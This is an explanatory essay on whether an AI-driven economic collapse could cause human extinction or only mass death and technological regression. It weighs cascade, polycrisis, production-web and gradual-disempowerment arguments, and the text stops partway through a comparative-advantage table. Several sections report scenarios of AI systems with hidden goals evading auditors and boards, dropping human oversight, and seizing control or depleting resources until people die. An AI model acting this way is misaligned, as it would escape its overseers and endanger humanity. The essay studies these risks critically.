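# Could an economic collapse caused by AI end in human extinction, or only in mass death and lost technology?

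## What would count as collapse, regression and extinction

Some writers think artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human survival by causing an economic collapse. They describe AI systems that replace most paid workers, or that run payments, freight and power and then fail, and they expect shortages, failing institutions and war to follow. Other writers answer that even a collapse that killed most people would leave survivors, so the result would be mass death and a long technological setback. The disagreement belongs to the study of existential risk, which examines events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

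People disagree partly because there is little evidence. No global industrial economy has ever collapsed, and researchers can't repeat such a collapse many times to see how often each outcome follows. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that estimates of such risks have to rest on whatever evidence exists, some inductive reasoning and a good deal of conjecture.

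Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people defining terms differently. AI researchers often state their fears as a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people can therefore both say 10% and mean quite different outcomes. A scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described in *Scientific American* how a team there counted only a complete wipeout, not a global catastrophe or a societal collapse.

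### Five outcomes

Economic collapse is a deep and lasting fall in output, trade and employment in which credit, payments or supply chains stop working. A recession does not qualify, and neither does a market crash on its own, however much wealth it destroys.

Civilisational collapse is much worse. The most precise definition comes from Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the survivors of various catastrophes would die out. Her list of critical systems consists of industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and working government. A system has collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output. Civilisation has collapsed when nearly all of these systems are down worldwide at the same time for more than six months. A continent without electricity would not meet this test if another continent's power stations were still running.

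Other authors define collapse differently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe it as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain contemporary global civilisation, and propose no universal numerical threshold. The philosopher William MacAskill uses "civilisational collapse" to mean the loss of the ability to make most industrial technology. This is closer to technological regression, which is the loss of the ability to make and run industrial technology, for decades or longer, while people survive.

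Human extinction is the death of every living human being. A catastrophe that killed billions but left a few thousand people on scattered islands would not be extinction. If the only survivors were a handful of people too old to have children, extinction would occur when the last of them died.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *The Precipice*, lists his three forms as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent dystopia. People survive in the last two, both of which Ord described to Fitch. In the collapse, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild and their descendants live as foragers for good. In the dystopia, a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole globe and never loses it. Sienicki and Sienicki add a case in which people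 stay numerous and even prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is going.

An invented example shows how far apart these outcomes lie. Suppose that automated payment systems fail across the world and stay down. Employers cannot pay wages, ships wait in port and factories close for want of parts. That is an economic collapse. Governments could still requisition grain, ration fuel and order power-station crews to their posts, and then civilisation in Rodriguez's sense would still be standing. (Rodriguez herself remarks that a collapsed world economy need not mean a collapsed civilisation, though she thinks the one could well bring on the other, since most industries depend on imported inputs.)

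If rationing also breaks down, and no country has a working grid, waterworks or government for eight months, civilisation has collapsed. If engineers in a few regions then restart some hydroelectric dams and rebuild industry from there within several years, technology has not regressed. If they fail because the spare parts and specialists are gone, their grandchildren may plough with oxen. Technology would then have regressed, but the species would still be alive. If distant descendants eventually redevelop steam engines and later technology, the disaster was not an existential catastrophe as Ord defines the term, despite the deaths.

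Nor do the outcomes have to come in this order. An engineered virus could in principle kill everyone while the shops were still open.

### The population arithmetic

The argument over extinction is almost entirely about death tolls close to 100 percent of the population, which are hard to picture. About 8 billion people are alive today.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion |
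| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 100% | 0 |

Nearly all of the deaths are in the upper rows of the table. Going from 50% to 90% killed adds 3.2 billion deaths, while going from 99.99% to 99.9999% adds 792,000. But the lower rows matter far more for the survival of the species. A minimum viable population is the smallest group that could be expected to persist and grow again, and Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.9999875% of everyone now alive to leave only 1,000 people. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

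The claim that "almost everyone would die" is compatible with very different futures. If 90% of people died, the world would still have about as many people as it did in the mid-1700s.

### How AI could be the cause

AI could bring on an economic collapse in several ways. Investors who had borrowed to build data centres might default if the expected revenue never came, and their defaults could cause banks to fail. Automation might remove wages faster than governments replaced them, so that households stopped buying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists mass unemployment among the risks that accumulate rather than strike suddenly. Firms and public services might hand production, freight and payments over to automated systems that then failed together. Sienicki and Sienicki connect this danger with institutions' reliance on the same models and infrastructure. Finally,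 AI systems and robots might trade with one another in a machine economy that needed few or no human workers or customers and grew while the human economy shrank.

Few writers think that unemployment alone would cause human extinction. Ord, in the interview with Fitch, treated AI-driven mass unemployment as a risk factor, meaning something that makes catastrophe more likely without being one itself. He had in mind the radical politics of the twentieth century and what distressed nations might try next. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, concedes that if people lost only their work, the upheaval would be excruciating but would probably not lead to extinction. Its author expects worse because AI would also outcompete people as owners of capital and as political actors, leaving them no other way to hold on to resources. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls the forecasts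 in gradual scenarios of this kind rather unlikely because they treat technical progress separately from the society in which it takes place.

Whatever starts the collapse, a further argument has to carry it to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this. Populations are spread out, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some can adapt, so evidence that AI could wreck global institutions is not yet evidence that it could kill the last survivors. Their probability notation makes the gap visible. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q stand for the chance that humanity avoids extinction once C has happened. Then:

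P(extinction) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(extinction without C)

If someone gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and survival after it (Q) a 99% chance, the first term is 0.2%. If they keep the 20% but lower Q to 50%, the first term rises to 10%. These numbers are only illustrations; Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. Much of the disagreement about collapse and extinction is about Q. The last term covers futures in which people die out without a general crash beforehand, so arguments about the resilience of survivors do not apply to it.

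Any value of Q also needs a time limit. Rodriguez asks about extinction within roughly a generation of the disaster and sets aside the possibility that a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation might lead to extinction later. That choice may explain part of the apparent disagreement between her and more pessimistic writers.

### Why the last one per cent matters to some philosophers

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it mattered enormously whether a collapse killed 99% of humanity or everyone, even if the difference would hardly seem worth arguing over to people living through it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say that the step from peace to the first war is the larger,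 but he believed that the step from 99% to 100% is very much greater.

The reason lies in what the survivors could still do. In *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, Coghlan traces Parfit's judgement to his hopes for moral philosophy, a young subject that he expected to progress more than any other, and that would end with the species. Coghlan would extend the thought to science, art, law and the rest of human achievement. Others count the future lives that would be lost. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives of normal length. By this measure, extinction would forfeit all those future lives, more than a million times the number of people now living.

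One reply is that a catastrophe is bad only because of what it does to the people who suffer it. At today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more than that, so going from peace to the first war adds 99 times as many deaths as going from the first war to the second. On this view, people who are never born lose nothing, because they never exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has defended a similar position on contractualist grounds, arguing that a principle that allowed extinction would wrong no one if it did nothing to living people against their will. The view implies that if everyone freely chose to have no children, the end of humanity would be no misfortune, which Parfit's side finds hard to accept. Defenders of the view accept this implication, and can add that they have ample reason to prevent any catastrophe that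 kills billions of people.

Most members of the public side with the reply, at least at first. Schubert and colleagues asked a British sample a version of Parfit's question in which the catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Of the 213 people in the control group who ranked the three outcomes as Parfit expected, only 23% judged the step to extinction to be the greater one. The proportion rose to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, to 50% when participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and extremely happy future. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook what comes later. Their results fit that reading, although the 77% figure also shows how much the answer depends on an optimistic picture of the future. *Lay beliefs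 about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which about two thirds of American and Chinese respondents called extinction a bad outcome, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the surviving 1% could recover, which is why he thinks the step from 99% to 100% is so large. If the 80 million survivors of an economic collapse could never rebuild, and their descendants farmed by hand until some later disaster killed them, much of what Parfit wanted to save would already be gone. For people who share his values, whether industry would return therefore matters almost as much as whether anyone would survive.

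There are three competing views of where an AI-driven collapse would lead. The first is that crises in the economy, in government and between states would worsen one another until nobody was left alive. The second is that extinction would not require a general crash, because a growing machine economy could take the land, energy and income that people need to live. The third is that some people would survive even a very deep collapse, but with mass death and a technological regression that could last for generations.

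## The view that a chain of AI-driven crises could end in extinction

In a cascade, each failure makes the next one more likely. For example, when one power station shuts down, nearby stations can become overloaded until the whole grid fails. Some philosophers think AI could start a cascade that runs through the economy, politics and the armed forces at once. The damage would come from many smaller harms that people could have survived one at a time, so no single AI system would have to be powerful or hostile enough to destroy civilisation.

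### Small harms and a triggering event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a superintelligent AI causes it abruptly. The usual example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It takes over the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off. Under her own accumulative hypothesis, a catastrophe could happen without superintelligent AI. Smaller disruptions build up over time and wear down society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a modest further shock sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse.

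She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A fault spreads along the connections, grows as other systems act on the faulty output, and may eventually push the whole network past a threshold where it changes suddenly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes the same kind of chain, in which one model's error becomes another model's input, and adds that technical uniformity makes such failures worse.

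Kasirzadeh allows that society may partly recover between shocks, but she expects fragility to rise overall. A city can get through a blackout if its fuel suppliers extend credit, its residents trust official instructions and its council can pay for overtime. The same blackout does far more harm if unemployment has emptied the council's budget and residents have received so many fake messages that they ignore instructions.

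Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-made falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens constantly.

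Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Too few new jobs have replaced them, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Governments have tried to introduce a universal basic income, but political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes have kept it inadequate. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc, each with its own technology and finance, and automated trading makes markets unstable.

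The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once. The blackouts cut off power to billions of people and bring down financial markets that were already unsound. Protests and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, and errors in AI systems that had seemed minor spread through health care and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, perhaps fought with AI weapons and without legal restraint.

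In this sequence, economic destabilisation is a background condition that leaves people unemployed and angry and banks fragile. The final crash begins with the loss of electricity, and the financial collapse follows. The scenario also stops short of extinction, ending with a world in which recovery is extremely hard and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. Kasirzadeh gives no death toll and does not describe how the last survivors would die.

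### Bales's polycrisis

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a similar picture using different evidence. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than separately because they interact. Bales excludes the familiar stories of AI takeover by assuming that power remains spread among many people, companies and governments, and that change is fast but slow enough for people to keep engaging with it. He assumes that AI agents become common, but that none pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip machine does. He also assumes that AI rapidly grows more capable and becomes part of the economy, the military and research.

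Bales makes three claims about such a world. The first is that AI would cause several distinct harms. His candidates include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, accidents in critical infrastructure, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His argument requires only enough of these to occur for the second claim to apply.

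The second claim is that the harms would make one another much worse. Some would damage a society's general ability to deal with problems, leaving it weaker against the rest. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that drains the state's resources. Repeated emergencies could exhaust the institutions that respond to them; Bales points to Britain during Covid, when the health system had little spare capacity at peak times. Rich people with private hospitals and gated estates might feel too little of the damage to act. Disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong.

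Bales notes that such effects can form loops and that a loop is most worrying when its force fades slowly. In a hypothetical example, an initial loss of 1 unit causes further rounds of damage. If each round is half as large as the one before, the total loss (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) never exceeds 2 units. If each round is 90% as large, the total approaches 10. If each round is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The argument therefore depends on how strongly the crises worsen each other, not just on whether they do, and Bales offers no measurement of this.

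The third claim is that the combined harm could amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales gives three main routes, and in two of them people survive. In one, dictators, monopolies or a few great powers use AI to gain extreme control and keep it indefinitely. In another, competition pushes governments and companies to hand one decision after another to AI systems, until nobody can steer society. Most people might then live barely tolerable lives. (This overlaps with the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes.)

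Extinction comes up only in the remaining route, in which AI agents seize control and then either kill everyone or build a world that people would not want. Bales argues that a polycrisis would make such an attempt easier, since AI systems might already hold most of the power and a divided society would be slow to notice the danger. He doesn't claim that it would give AI agents a reason to try. He relaxes his opening assumptions to consider this route. A footnote adds that a weakened society could be more exposed to pandemics or nuclear war, and that someone could use new AI-designed weapons.

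None of the three routes ends in an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The route to dictatorship even requires some states to become stronger, though Bales suggests that weak government might come first and make a coup possible. He therefore supports the early part of the economic argument, in which job losses lead to unrest and weaker states, but his conclusion is mostly about who holds power afterwards.

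### From lost wages to the next shock

Neither philosopher traces the full path from lost wages to human extinction, but their arguments supply most of the steps, and the rest can be filled in.

The chain begins when automation destroys paid work faster than new work appears. Bales accepts that higher productivity and new kinds of job might make up for the loss in the long run, but he thinks unemployment could still rise while workers retrain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart in which people lose economically viable jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

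Governments come under pressure next, because they tax wages heavily through income tax and social contributions. Imagine an economy with an output of 100, split into 60 of wages and 40 of profits. The state takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits, which gives it 24. Now suppose that wages fall by 40%, to 36, and the lost wages go to the owners of the machines as profits. Revenue drops to 20.4, a fall of 15%, just as far more people need help. These figures are invented, but they show that the state could still tax the money. Raising the tax on profits to about 21% would restore the old revenue. This link in the chain therefore holds only if companies can block or avoid the tax, as they do in Kasirzadeh's scenario, or if output collapses.

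A government that can't raise the money cuts pensions, police and repairs. It may also face organised opposition. Bales draws on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue in different ways that inequality leads to instability. As inequality grows, more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a population that feels shut out. Years of unrest and attempted coups leave the state less able to carry out its other functions.

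Shortage follows in two stages. At first, warehouses are full but people go hungry because they have no money. A competent government could solve this with rations or cash. Later, the goods run out as power lines go unrepaired, importers lose their credit and gangs rob lorries. Hungry regions may then fight over what remains, and governments may look abroad for food and fuel or blame other countries for the crisis.

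Another disaster then strikes, perhaps a pandemic or an attack on the grid. In a functioning country, laboratories would identify the virus and engineers would restart the power stations. In this scenario, the specialists have left or are fighting, the reserves are gone and nobody believes radio announcements. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a society can still have equipment and expertise but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. The second disaster therefore does much more damage than it would have alone, and leaves even less protection against a third.

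### What an extinction argument would have to explain

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose October 2026 preprint provided the probability notation in the previous section, propose testing such stories by writing down every transition from the first failure to the final outcome and listing the barriers that could interrupt each one. Each transition needs its own evidence. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail, and they state that a financial collapse does not show that all three would.

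The chain passes the early parts of this test better than the later ones. Lost wages could strain a state, and a weak state could fail to prevent hunger, both through recognisable mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki also cite models by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues in which networks are more vulnerable when they depend on one another. But they caution that applying these models to real infrastructure requires evidence about its connections and safeguards, and that the models do not establish a route to extinction.

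Conditional probabilities make it easier to see how much each link contributes. A conditional probability is the chance that something happens given that something else already has. If the six steps are S1 to S6, then:

P(all six) = P(S1) × P(S2 given S1) × P(S3 given S1 and S2) × … × P(S6 given S1 to S5)

All the numbers in the following table are invented. The second column gives the chance that each step happens, whether or not the others do. The third gives its chance if every earlier step has happened. The fourth covers a scenario where governments have learned to tax profits, so lost wages seldom lead to lost revenue.

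| Step | Overall chance | Chance after all earlier steps | The same, with profits taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: lasting loss of wages | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| S2: unreplaced loss of tax revenue | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| S3: government too weak to function | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| S4: severe shortage | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| S5: large-scale conflict | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| S6: failure to contain the next shock, and global catastrophe | 5% | 50% | 50% |
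| Product | 0.0015% | 2.25% | 0.225% |

The strongest part of the case for a cascade is that disasters that look improbable separately can be fairly likely as a sequence, because one can make the next more likely. A bankrupt government, for example, is much more likely to fail than a solvent one. When such links are taken into account, the chance of the whole sequence is 2.25%. That is 1,500 times the figure of about 1 in 67,000 that a sceptic would get by multiplying the steps' overall chances as if they were unrelated.

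The last column shows the opposite effect. The tax reform makes one step ten times less likely, which makes the whole sequence ten times less likely, even though the probabilities of the other five steps are unchanged. A food reserve that prevented severe shortage nine times out of ten would reduce the overall probability just as much.

The 2.25% is only the chance of a global catastrophe. Extinction requires a seventh step, in which the survivors die out too. If that step had a 1% chance, as in the earlier example, this chain would end in extinction about once in 4,400 cases. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales argues for a particular probability here, and the first six steps don't determine it. Hunger and war are reasons to expect enormous loss of life, but they might not kill everyone.

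These scenarios may also overstate the earlier links in the chain. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops all run in the harmful direction, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs can vote, strike or join movements that force governments to change course. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does say that societies correct themselves and that this ability weakens as disruptions accumulate. But her scenario includes little of the resistance one would expect before that ability was gone.

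Public reaction could also make a crisis worse. The same critique gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Fear of what AI is about to do could likewise start a crisis before AI does it. A realistic account of the chain would have to include both calming and harmful reactions at every step, and nobody yet knows which would prevail.

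*The AI Risk Spectrum* says mass unemployment could destabilise whole economies, but places it among catastrophes from which humanity can generally recover. It puts the probability of irrecoverable collapse as extremely low, but relies on Rodriguez for this, so it adds no evidence independent of hers.

### What the cascade's defenders can answer

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without anything like extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that none of them was as tightly connected as the modern world, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast and far, but weaker evidence that one can cause irreversible collapse, since farms, power stations and governments mostly kept working.

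Kasirzadeh and Bales can also reply that they don't need to prove extinction, because they are writing about existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that people survive. This is a fair reply, but they still have a burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki also ask for an argument about permanence, and point out that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't show that it never will. Kasirzadeh describes conditions in which rebuilding would be very difficult, but does not explain why it would remain impossible for later generations.

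A better reply is that safeguards often depend on the same things, so one good safeguard is less likely to save the situation than the table suggests. Suppose that three emergency systems each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in 1,000 cases. If all three need the same electricity grid, and the grid is down 5% of the time, they fail together in at least 1 case in 20. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this point and warn against assuming that protective layers are independent. They add that blocking one pathway may leave others open. Taxing profits would not stop a cyberattack like the one Kasirzadeh describes, which causes shortages without a prior loss of revenue.

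Shared dependence explains how all the institutions of a modern country could fail in the same week, but it does much less to explain why people who grow their own food and have never relied on those institutions would die. Those who argue that the cascade could end in extinction therefore need something that would kill these people directly. Bales's footnote suggests a possible answer, which is that economic collapse could leave the world with almost no defences against an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

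The economic collapse would then be what Ord calls a risk factor. To know how much it contributed, one would have to compare the danger of the same pandemic with and without the collapse. If a virus had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone without the collapse and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it (again, invented figures), the collapse would account for nine tenths of the danger. The difference could also be smaller, or the collapse could even reduce the danger. It would leave fewer doctors and vaccines, but also fewer flights to carry the virus to remote places and fewer working laboratories where anyone could make it.

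Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares his work to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers examine failures that could happen without first proving that they will. By that standard, the chain from lost wages to global disaster is worth examining, since governments can already strengthen several of the weak points it depends on. But showing that a polycrisis is plausible isn't enough to support a forecast of extinction, and Bales doesn't make one.

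## The view that people could die out while a machine economy grows

In the scenarios below, production keeps rising, whereas in the cascades described so far, factories and power stations shut down. Mines, foundries and data centres supply one another, but people die because they no longer own or earn enough to pay for food, land and energy.

An ordinary famine tends to ease as people die, because each death leaves more land and grain for the living. In a machine economy, a solar farm or a factory can take over each abandoned field. The last thousand people would then be bidding against the same machines as the first billion to die, and food would be no cheaper for them.

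*Gradual Disempowerment* credits the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018) with suggesting that AI could bring back Malthusian conditions, in which a growing population strains what the land can supply. Most of the growing population would now be machines. Basic necessities could become too expensive for people, who might also be too weak to defend their property.

### Critch's production web

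Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described such a scenario in detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's accounts, workflow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even resolve disputes. Firms that automate gain an advantage over their competitors, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, and firms sometimes replace even their chief executives.

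The most automated firms make deals faster than anyone else and start trading with one another. Some deal in materials, property, construction or utilities. Others are manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a site. Together, these firms can keep going without buying from any company outside the group. Critch calls this group the production web. One of the firms then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

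At this stage most people are doing well, because the web sells them plentiful goods at very low prices. But nobody knows exactly what the companies' goals are, because those goals are large, opaque networks of parameters. Early training tuned them for productive business, and they amount roughly to maximising production. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts offer no remedy, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains.

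Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy, so less and less of what they make is useful to people. Industry gradually uses up or spoils farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, until nobody can survive.

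Critch retells the story with the details changed, and every version ends in human extinction. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep the companies' business. Countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. Governments find that they could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, after little more than a year, factories are building other factories across the Earth's surface, five more each day.

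He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues no matter which people, firms or machines perform each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding whoever produces fastest. Reforming or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

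The early steps are easy to picture, since firms already adopt software for fear of falling behind. The final step has much less support. Critch doesn't estimate how much industry, or how much time, it would take to make the air unbreathable. Yet in a 2024 statement quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, he gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of them. He put most of that probability on a handover in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. These numbers are his personal judgements and don't follow from the production web story.

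### What an aligned company would do

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), challenged the story in a comment on Critch's post. He argued that a company whose AI managers were aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked at what point such a company would spend its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition explains why companies produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned managers would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be badly misaligned, and that the story is dangerous only to the extent that they are.

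Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. For example, an automated chief executive might consult its board before every major decision. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to stop, even after it warns them that its decisions will then suit them less well. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. On this account, people lose control because of that failure, even though each company's AI was trying to follow instructions.

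They also disagreed about the cost of keeping people alive. Christiano thought it would be a tiny share of a machine economy's output, too small to put companies that paid it at a serious disadvantage. The size of that share matters because its effect on growth compounds. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. The first reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while the second spends 1% of its output on people, reinvests the rest and grows by 19.8%. After 50 years, the first group is only about 9% larger. If the second group spent 20% of its output on people, it would grow by 16% a year, and the first would end up more than five times its size.

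Critch agreed that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but he thought companies that ignored human needs would have a significant early advantage, while the machine economy was still small. That is plausible, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output today. Even so, the slower group in the second case becomes more than 1,600 times richer over the 50 years and can easily feed its people. Slower growth would lead to starvation only if the faster group also took or poisoned what the slower group owned, so Christiano saw war and insecure property rights as the main dangers.

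A reviewer who otherwise admired Critch's post objected that its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a firm that automates too much. Both would slow the process and give governments more time to act, though they might not stop it.

### Gradual disempowerment

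The companies in Critch's scenario have goals that nobody intended. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through incremental progress in AI, without an abrupt takeover. The longer paper adds that this could happen even if each AI system does the task it was given.

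Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions look after people at all. They do so partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people. Workers receive about 60% of American output as pay, and their spending guides what companies make. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than their deliberate choices do, and that it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Their example is states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less.

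AI could end this dependence. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to companies that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. The state could restrain companies, and public opinion could restrain both, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs the other way. For example, AI companies can spend their profits on advertising and on lobbying for looser rules, which then bring in more profit. Redistribution would also shift power from citizens to officials if citizens lived on state payments and no longer funded the state through their taxes.

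Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the resulting loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is wealthy by economic measures. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on, because other customers pay more. Goods that take a lot of land or energy would probably become expensive first, and some necessities would later disappear from the market, while virtual entertainment remained cheap.

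Kulveit and colleagues argue that past oppression had a limit. Governments and movements have seized property and committed genocide, but they always needed many living people to work and fight for them, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A system that ran on machines would not face this limit. They add that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources. They conclude that extinction or something like it is plausible.

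This reasoning supports a prediction of misery better than one of extinction. People may need a lot of resources to flourish, but a population of a few thousand could survive on very little. A machine economy could take nearly everything and still leave enough for them by accident. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would lead to extinction has to explain why people would lose even that remnant. Pollution of the kind Critch describes would be enough, as would a deliberate decision to remove people, but a loss of influence alone doesn't imply either.

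People also disagree about whether those in power would let this happen. Shareholders, directors and politicians mostly want to keep their power. If AI systems gave them honest advice, they could ask which arrangements would make them lose control and refuse to adopt them. They could do this out of self-interest and without a worldwide agreement. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect rivals to push aside anyone who resists. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power in times of rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their initial advantages. The example supports the forecast of relative decline better than the forecast of extinction, because the aristocrats lost their dominance but still had enough to live on.

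### Grace's link between unemployment and extinction

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that job losses and extinction from AI would usually have the same cause. Most people treat them as separate worries, and many who take job losses seriously regard extinction as science fiction. Grace argues that people will build independent AI agents that do everything better than humans, and will fail to give them the right goals. People will then have to compete with more capable agents that have different goals, and will be less able to get resources or use them for their own ends.

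An AI agent might deliberately kill everyone, but Grace considers that an extreme and unprecedented use of superior ability. Ordinary uses include earning a salary, investing it, forming alliances and persuading voters. If AI did all of these better than people, people could be ruined without being attacked. She therefore sees unemployment as the most visible sign of a much wider loss of power, and finds it implausible that people could be useless as employees but still successful as political strategists.

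Grace concedes that job losses alone would probably not lead to extinction. She also accepts that either could happen without the other. People could be unemployed but safe if AI cared about them in the right way, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI could kill them while they still had jobs.

Given this concession, Grace's argument depends most on the premise that powerful AI agents would have agendas of their own. Plenty of people already live well without working because they have pensions, savings or property. If AI took every job but its owners kept control of it, those owners would still eat, however badly they treated everyone else. Extinction would require the owners to lose their property as well, which Grace expects because the AI agents would be pursuing their own agendas. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all her predictions about employment without expecting extinction.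 Mass unemployment would be evidence for her first premise, that AI will become very capable, but it would be little evidence about the AI's goals.

### Trade at a starvation wage

The theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people in a machine economy would earn enough to buy the food they need. The theory is economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to sell. It correctly holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work where its relative advantage is greatest or its relative disadvantage smallest.

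In this example, which uses invented figures, a machine and a person can each spend the day making designs or packing crates.

| | Designs in a day | Crates in a day |
|---|---|---|
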